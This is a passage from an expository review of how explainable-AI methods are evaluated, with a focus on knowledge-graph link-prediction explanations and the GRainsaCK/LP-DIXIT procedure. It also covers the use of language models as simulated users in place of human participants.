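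The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is a minimum because some of the other 18,001 papers may also have tested something with people. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had "human" or "user" almost directly before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". It did not include the common phrase "user study" or the word "participants". Biessmann and Refiano's abstract, for example, describes an experiment with people but contains none of the required phrases.

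Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. The undercount may be larger, since Nauta and colleagues found that about one in five papers introducing an explanation method evaluated it with users. However, Nauta and colleagues reviewed only large conferences, while the Scopus search covered the whole field. By either count, researchers publish most explanation methods without testing them with users.

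Some of the 128 papers also offer little evidence of usefulness. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, participants only judged whether a method was explainable or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one.

### Software with user-facing labels

*Compare-xAI*, by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, gives each explanation method a "comprehensibility" score, although nobody read the explanations to produce it. The score comes from 22 automatic tests, which the benchmark runs on more than 16 methods. In one test, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play the same role, so a method passes if it gives them equal importance. The comprehensibility score is the average of a method's results in five groups of tests: fidelity, fragility (whether an attacker can manipulate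 the explanation), stability, simplicity, and stress tests with large or sparse data.

They reason that each failed test means extra work for users, such as running an unstable method several times, before they can interpret its output correctly. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't measure how much work users did, and they excluded human evaluation to keep the benchmark objective. A method could pass every test and still produce a chart that most people misread. The "simplicity" tests also check mathematical rules, such as whether the method ignores a feature that the model doesn't use. "Reliability" would be a more accurate name for the overall score.

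OpenHEXAI, by contrast, is software for running studies with people. It standardises most of what a research team would otherwise have to build:

- The material: seven tabular datasets, five of them from OpenXAI, each with two trained models and six attribution methods.
- The procedure: a web application that takes participants through consent, instructions with an attention check, 20 decisions and a final questionnaire.
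- The measures: accuracy, time per decision, over-reliance, under-reliance, two fairness measures and 16 survey questions.
- The planning and reporting: estimates of the number of participants and the cost, and a card for recording who took part and how the researchers designed the study.

With OpenHEXAI, a team can change the dataset or explanation method in a configuration file and recruit participants through Prolific. The software supports only studies in which people make decisions with a model's help, so it can't directly test simulatability, which is whether people can predict the model's output. Its questionnaire does ask participants whether they think they could. In 2024, Ma and colleagues promised to keep updating the software and to add text and images, but it is unclear how much of this they have done.

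### Why libraries leave people out

Cost is the most obvious reason. Makridis and colleagues call recruiting real users slow and expensive, and use personas generated by a language model instead. But a small study can be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, which is modest compared with the cost of the computation that ROAR requires.

Studies with people cost far more when the differences to be detected are small. Ma and colleagues calculated from their results that a similar comparison would need 154 participants for German Credit but 22,395 for the prisoner data. They budgeted $2,000 for 371 people, or about $5.40 each, so the two studies would cost roughly $830 and $120,000. Library developers could not afford to test for such small improvements after every change to an explanation method. But an improvement that takes 22,000 people to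 detect may not matter much to any one user.

Results also depend on the task. Saliency was one of the least useful methods in the husky task and one of the most useful in the leaf task, so it is better to report results by task than to give each method a single, misleading usefulness score. This variation is not a good reason to prefer automatic scores, because they also change with the model, the data and the baseline value.

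Quantus' developers raise the more basic objection that people are poor judges of whether an explanation is correct. This objection applies to ratings but not to simulation tasks, in which participants never judge the explanation. Suh and colleagues point out that researchers use machine-learning benchmarks such as ImageNet even though these contain human biases too.

The hardest problem with human studies is repeating them. Anyone can rerun a metric on a new explanation method within minutes and get a comparable score, whereas a human study needs new participants and, as Ma and colleagues note, its own ethics approval. Software can reduce this work but not eliminate it. Colin and colleagues released their data and code, and each participant in their design sees only one type of explanation, so a team with a new method needs only one new group of about 30 people for each task. The team can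 compare that group's results with those of the earlier groups, provided that the new participants are similar to the earlier ones.

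## Simulated users: GRainsaCK and knowledge-graph explanations

Several research groups have tried using language models as stand-ins for users to avoid recruiting new participants for every study. One group, at the University of Bari, developed GRainsaCK, a library for evaluating explanations of facts that a model has added to a knowledge graph.

### What explains a predicted fact

Most knowledge graphs are incomplete. Link prediction fills the gaps by answering queries such as "Nick Mason, record label, ?". The usual predictor represents each person, company or relation as a list of numbers learned from the stored facts. It scores every entity that could complete the query and answers with the highest-scoring one. An explanation identifies the stored facts that led to that answer.

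d'Amato (2025), in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, uses an example in which the predictor answers "Capitol Records". The explanation is that Mason's band is Pink Floyd and that Pink Floyd's label is Capitol Records. Explanations of such a prediction can take several forms:

- One fact, such as "Nick Mason, associated band, Pink Floyd".
- A set of facts, which may all be about Mason and need not connect him to the label.
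- A path, such as the two facts that lead from Mason through Pink Floyd to Capitol Records.
- A rule, such as "musicians have the same label as their band", which the case of Ringo Starr, the Beatles and Parlophone would support.

Many explanation methods can produce only some of these. *Explaining link prediction* (Rossi, 2022) introduced Kelpie, which searches for combinations of training facts, but only among facts that mention the subject of the prediction. It could therefore return Mason's membership of Pink Floyd but not the band's record label. *eXpath* (2024) criticises this restriction with an example from materials science, in which a model predicts that a material is made with the solvent dichloromethane. One path explains the prediction by a second material that appears in the same paper and uses the same solvent, but Kelpie would pick out only single links.

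A later version, Kelpie++, groups similar facts. To explain the prediction that the actress Gabourey Sidibe is American, Kelpie lists three productions she appeared in. Kelpie++ reports that she acted in films and in a television series, with the titles listed under each heading.

### Removing the facts and retraining

The stored facts are the predictor's training data, so the usual test resembles the retraining tests for influential training examples. The evaluator deletes the facts given as the explanation, retrains the predictor and checks how far its original answer drops in the ranking. A large drop means the facts were necessary.

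Testing whether the facts are sufficient is harder, because a predictor can't learn anything meaningful from only two or three facts. Kelpie's developers instead transfer the facts to other entities. In the Mason example, they would add "associated band, Pink Floyd" to ten other musicians and check whether Capitol Records rises in the ranking for them. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025), Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues point out that this excludes most of a path, since only facts about the subject can be transferred.

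Researchers usually summarise the new ranks with Hits@k, which counts the answers still among the top k, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank. For explanations that should be necessary, lower values are better. Lonardi and colleagues use two predictions that both start at rank 2 to show how MRR can mislead.

| Method | New ranks | Average drop in rank | MRR (lower is better) |
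|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 8 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.38 |

Methods 2 and 3 cause the same total drop, but method 2 does better on MRR because MRR gives more weight to changes near the top of the ranking. Hits@10 would be identical for all three methods.

They also ran four explanation methods on 50 correct, top-ranked predictions from FB15k-237, a standard knowledge graph. CRIAGE and Data Poisoning (DP) estimate which single fact most affects a prediction, and AnyBURL uses logical rules mined from the graph. They tested Kelpie both with explanations of any length and with explanations limited to a single fact.

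| Method | Average number of facts | Average drop in rank | MRR | Still ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| DP | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

Kelpie's lead depends heavily on the length of its explanations, since its average drop halves when it may remove only one fact. Lonardi and colleagues therefore argue that a larger effect doesn't by itself make a longer explanation better than a short one. DP beats single-fact Kelpie on the average drop but loses on the other two measures, and the difference in the last column is one prediction out of 50.

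Most answers stayed in first place whichever method chose the facts. The explanations may have been poor, or the graph may have contained the same information elsewhere, for example as "Pink Floyd, member, Nick Mason". The table has no row for randomly chosen facts, so readers can't tell how much of each drop comes from retraining alone.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare, because they don't all use this test. Some delete facts and others add them. CrossE, a method that explains predictions with paths, counts how many similar paths connect similar entities, which measures how typical the explanation is rather than what the predictor relied on.

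### How new GRainsaCK is

Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) state in *GRAINSACK* that no existing benchmarking library covers explanations of link predictions. They also state that none measures how useful an explanation is to users by forward simulatability variation, which is the change in someone's ability to guess the predictor's answer once they see the explanation.

Barile and colleagues are right about the coverage of Quantus, OpenXAI and GraphXAI, but GRainsaCK was not the first benchmark for knowledge-graph explanations. *LinkLogic* (2024) had already presented one together with a new explanation method, and they don't discuss it in their review of related work. GRainsaCK differs in being reusable software for comparing many methods.

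The claim about utility is correct only for the particular measure it names. OpenHEXAI was already measuring how explanations affect people's decisions in 2024, though only for tabular data. Language models had also replaced people in simulation tests of other explanations, such as the concept-based ones that ConSim tests. GRainsaCK's contribution is to bring this kind of test to knowledge graphs.

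### How LP-DIXIT scores an explanation

GRainsaCK scores explanations with a procedure called LP-DIXIT, which the same group introduced at the Web Conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Record the predictor's answer to a query.
2. Give a language model the query without the explanation and record its answer.
3. Give it the query again, this time with the explanation.
4. Score each of the language model's answers 1 if it matches the predictor's and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the first score from the second.

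If q is the query, x the explanation, S the language model's answer and I the score for a match, then:

F(q, x) = I(q, S(q, x)) − I(q, S(q, no explanation))

Suppose the predictor answers "Capitol Records" for Nick Mason. Without an explanation, the language model answers "EMI", which scores 0. Given the two facts about Pink Floyd, it answers "Capitol Records", which scores 1. The explanation's score is 1 − 0 = 1.

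| Without the explanation | With the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Match | 1 |
| Match | Match | 0 |
| No match | No match | 0 |
| Match | No match | −1 |

The average score over many predictions equals the language model's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. An average of 0 can mean that the explanations made no difference, as with scores of (0, 0, 0, 0), or that they helped as often as they misled, as with (−1, −1, 1, 1). GRainsaCK also reports the share of each score, which distinguishes these two cases.

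The shares are also ambiguous because a score of 0 can mean either that the language model already answered correctly without the explanation or that the explanation failed to help. Reporting the model's accuracy without explanations would resolve this. If that accuracy is 0.8, at most a fifth of the explanations can score 1, so even perfect explanations would average only 0.2. A low average on a graph of famous people may therefore reflect how often the model answers correctly without help more than the quality of the explanations.

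The prompt can include solved examples, a short list of possible answers, both or neither. The list stops the language model from naming something that isn't in the graph, but it also makes guessing easier. Two teams' scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same prompt and the same language model.

### The library and its validation data

GRainsaCK builds on PyKEEN, a library for training link predictors. A user lists the graphs, predictors, explanation methods and language models to compare, and one command trains the predictors, selects top-ranked predictions, generates the explanations and scores them. If several methods explain the same predictor, the software trains that predictor only once.

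The library includes CRIAGE, DP, Kelpie and Kelpie++. It also has three random baselines, which select facts that share the prediction's subject, relation or object. Users can add their own methods.

To check whether the language model is a good substitute for a user, GRainsaCK compares LP-DIXIT's scores with three datasets of labelled explanations.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
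| FR200K | French royal families, with 2,125 entities and 12,357 facts from DBpedia | Users rated how intuitive each explanation was |
| FRUNI | Invented university students | The explanations follow from handwritten rules and count as good |
| FTREE | Invented family trees | The explanations follow from handwritten rules and count as good |

In *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025), the same group reports overall agreement between LP-DIXIT and user evaluations. The data can give this conclusion only limited support. Only FR200K contains human judgements, and those measure plausibility, not usefulness. In FRUNI and FTREE, every explanation counts as good, so a faulty procedure that always returned 1 would agree perfectly with those datasets.

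The labels for FR200K also depend on how GRainsaCK converts users' ratings, which range from 0 to 1, into −1, 0 and 1. It splits them by quantiles, which depend only on the order of the ratings. If users rated nearly all the explanations highly, the lowest of these ratings would still become −1, the label for a useless or misleading explanation.

The GRainsaCK paper gives no agreement figures and does not compare explanation methods. Its evaluation consists of sample set-ups and an automatic code-quality check, which gave a score of 9.49 out of 10. Barile and colleagues planned to release benchmark results later.

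The earlier paper did compare methods, and found that the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. In Lonardi and colleagues' removal test, by contrast, Kelpie's longer explanations had about twice the effect of its single facts. The two results are compatible, because deleting four facts disturbs the predictor more than deleting one, while three extra facts may only distract a reader. It is an open question whether they distract people as much as they distract a language model.

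### When the language model already knows the answer

LP-DIXIT is supposed to measure whether someone can guess what the predictor will answer. But the language model is prompted to complete the fact so that it is true, and the prompt doesn't mention the predictor. GRainsaCK also selects its test predictions from facts in the graph that the predictor ranks highly, so the predictor's answer is the one recorded in the graph. A language model can match that answer from general knowledge without learning anything about the predictor.

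This selection also leaves out the cases where an explanation could be most useful to a user. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives Parlophone as Mason's label because it confused two bands. A good explanation would expose the confusion, and a user who knows the right answer would reject the prediction. LP-DIXIT would give this explanation no credit unless the language model repeated the error.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how much prior knowledge matters when language models simulate text classifiers. They chose test inputs so that the classifier was right on exactly half, which means that always giving the true label would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do so, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without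 seeing any of its predictions, probably because the same texts mislead both models.

Poché and colleagues tested word attributions, concepts and written reasons with four language models and found that explanations added little. Three models showed small gains, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. GRainsaCK's sample set-ups all use a version of Llama 3.1.

The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the score. For a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both scored 0.712. The clearest gains came on a harder task that involved easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

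A more explicit prompt may not solve the problem, because scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues told the language models to simulate the classifier. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. But stronger models have also learned more facts, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

Invented graphs such as FRUNI and FTREE prevent a language model from relying on prior knowledge, because it can't have learned who is related to whom among fictional people. GRainsaCK uses these graphs for validation. They would also suit comparisons between explanation methods, although they are much simpler than real knowledge graphs.

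### When the explanation contains the answer

Hiding familiar names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. ConSim replaces class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the language model has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues deliberately included an explanation that only revealed the hidden name, for example by linking Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It gave no information about how the classifier worked, yet it outscored every real concept-based method.

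LP-DIXIT is vulnerable to a more direct form of this leak. The explanation of Mason's label includes the fact "Pink Floyd, record label, Capitol Records", and the language model can score 1 by copying the last two words. Any path from the subject to the answer must name the answer, so the test could favour paths for this reason alone.

One of GRainsaCK's random baselines can show how serious this problem is. It selects random facts that share the prediction's object, so for the Mason query it might select "Capitol Records, founded by, Johnny Mercer". This fact is unrelated to Mason, but it names a record label, which may be enough for the language model to guess correctly. If this baseline scores nearly as well as Kelpie, the scores mostly measure copying. Comparisons that use only the baseline with facts about the subject would miss the problem.

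Human participants could also copy answers from the explanations, so careful studies hide the explanations during the test. Another way to prevent copying is counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses to compare attributions put into words with reasons that language models write themselves. For a knowledge graph, the question could be whether the predictor would still answer "Capitol Records" if it had never seen that Mason belonged to Pink Floyd. Retraining the predictor without that fact would give the correct answer, which the language model couldn't find by copying a name.

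### Generated personas

In VirtualXAI, Makridis and colleagues use language models to generate opinions instead of predictions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 life stories and selected a balanced set of 100. Each became a persona with an age, a profession, a level of AI expertise and preferences about explanations. The personas then filled in a questionnaire on four methods for tabular data: SHAP, LIME, permutation feature importance and partial dependence plots. Permutation feature importance shuffles a feature's values to measure how much the model depends on it, and partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature.

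The personas rated partial dependence plots highest for interpretability in nearly every field, from medicine to business. Makridis and colleagues list detailed scores for two datasets, and in both, these plots had the lowest fidelity of the four methods. The plots scored 0.74 for heart disease and 0.71 for wine quality, while SHAP scored 0.82 and 0.85.

These ratings are weaker evidence of usefulness than LP-DIXIT's scores, because an opinion has no right answer to check it against. Even real students' ratings did not predict which explanations helped them in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The language model also wrote preferences about explanations into the personas' profiles, so the ratings may partly reflect those preferences. The 100 personas' ratings are not independent either, because one model generated all the personas. If GPT-4o-mini has learned that people consider partial dependence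 plots intuitive, most of its personas are likely to agree.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave language models and people the same kind of task. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a model's answer. They then predicted the model's answer to a changed question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, they also saw the model's written explanation of its first answer.

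| Who made the predictions | Gain in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Stronger language model | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| 28 people | 0.02 |

People's accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but a simulated study would have greatly overstated the benefit to people.

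The gains aren't perfectly comparable. The figures for the language models average over explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often once they had an explanation. A direct comparison on the questions that people answered avoids the first difference. In that comparison, the language model agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, while random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time.

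Participants' comments suggest one reason for the small human gain. Some first guessed correctly, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous.

Yes-or-no questions about general knowledge are quite different from link prediction, so these results don't show how well LP-DIXIT represents its users. Agreement between people and the language model therefore has to be measured on link prediction itself, by giving both the same queries and explanations. In October 2025, d'Amato listed such a user study among the next steps for LP-DIXIT, along with a finer score than −1, 0 and 1. Biomedicine would be a natural setting, since Lonardi and colleagues cite laboratory work there in which explanations of predicted links significantly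 helped scientists.
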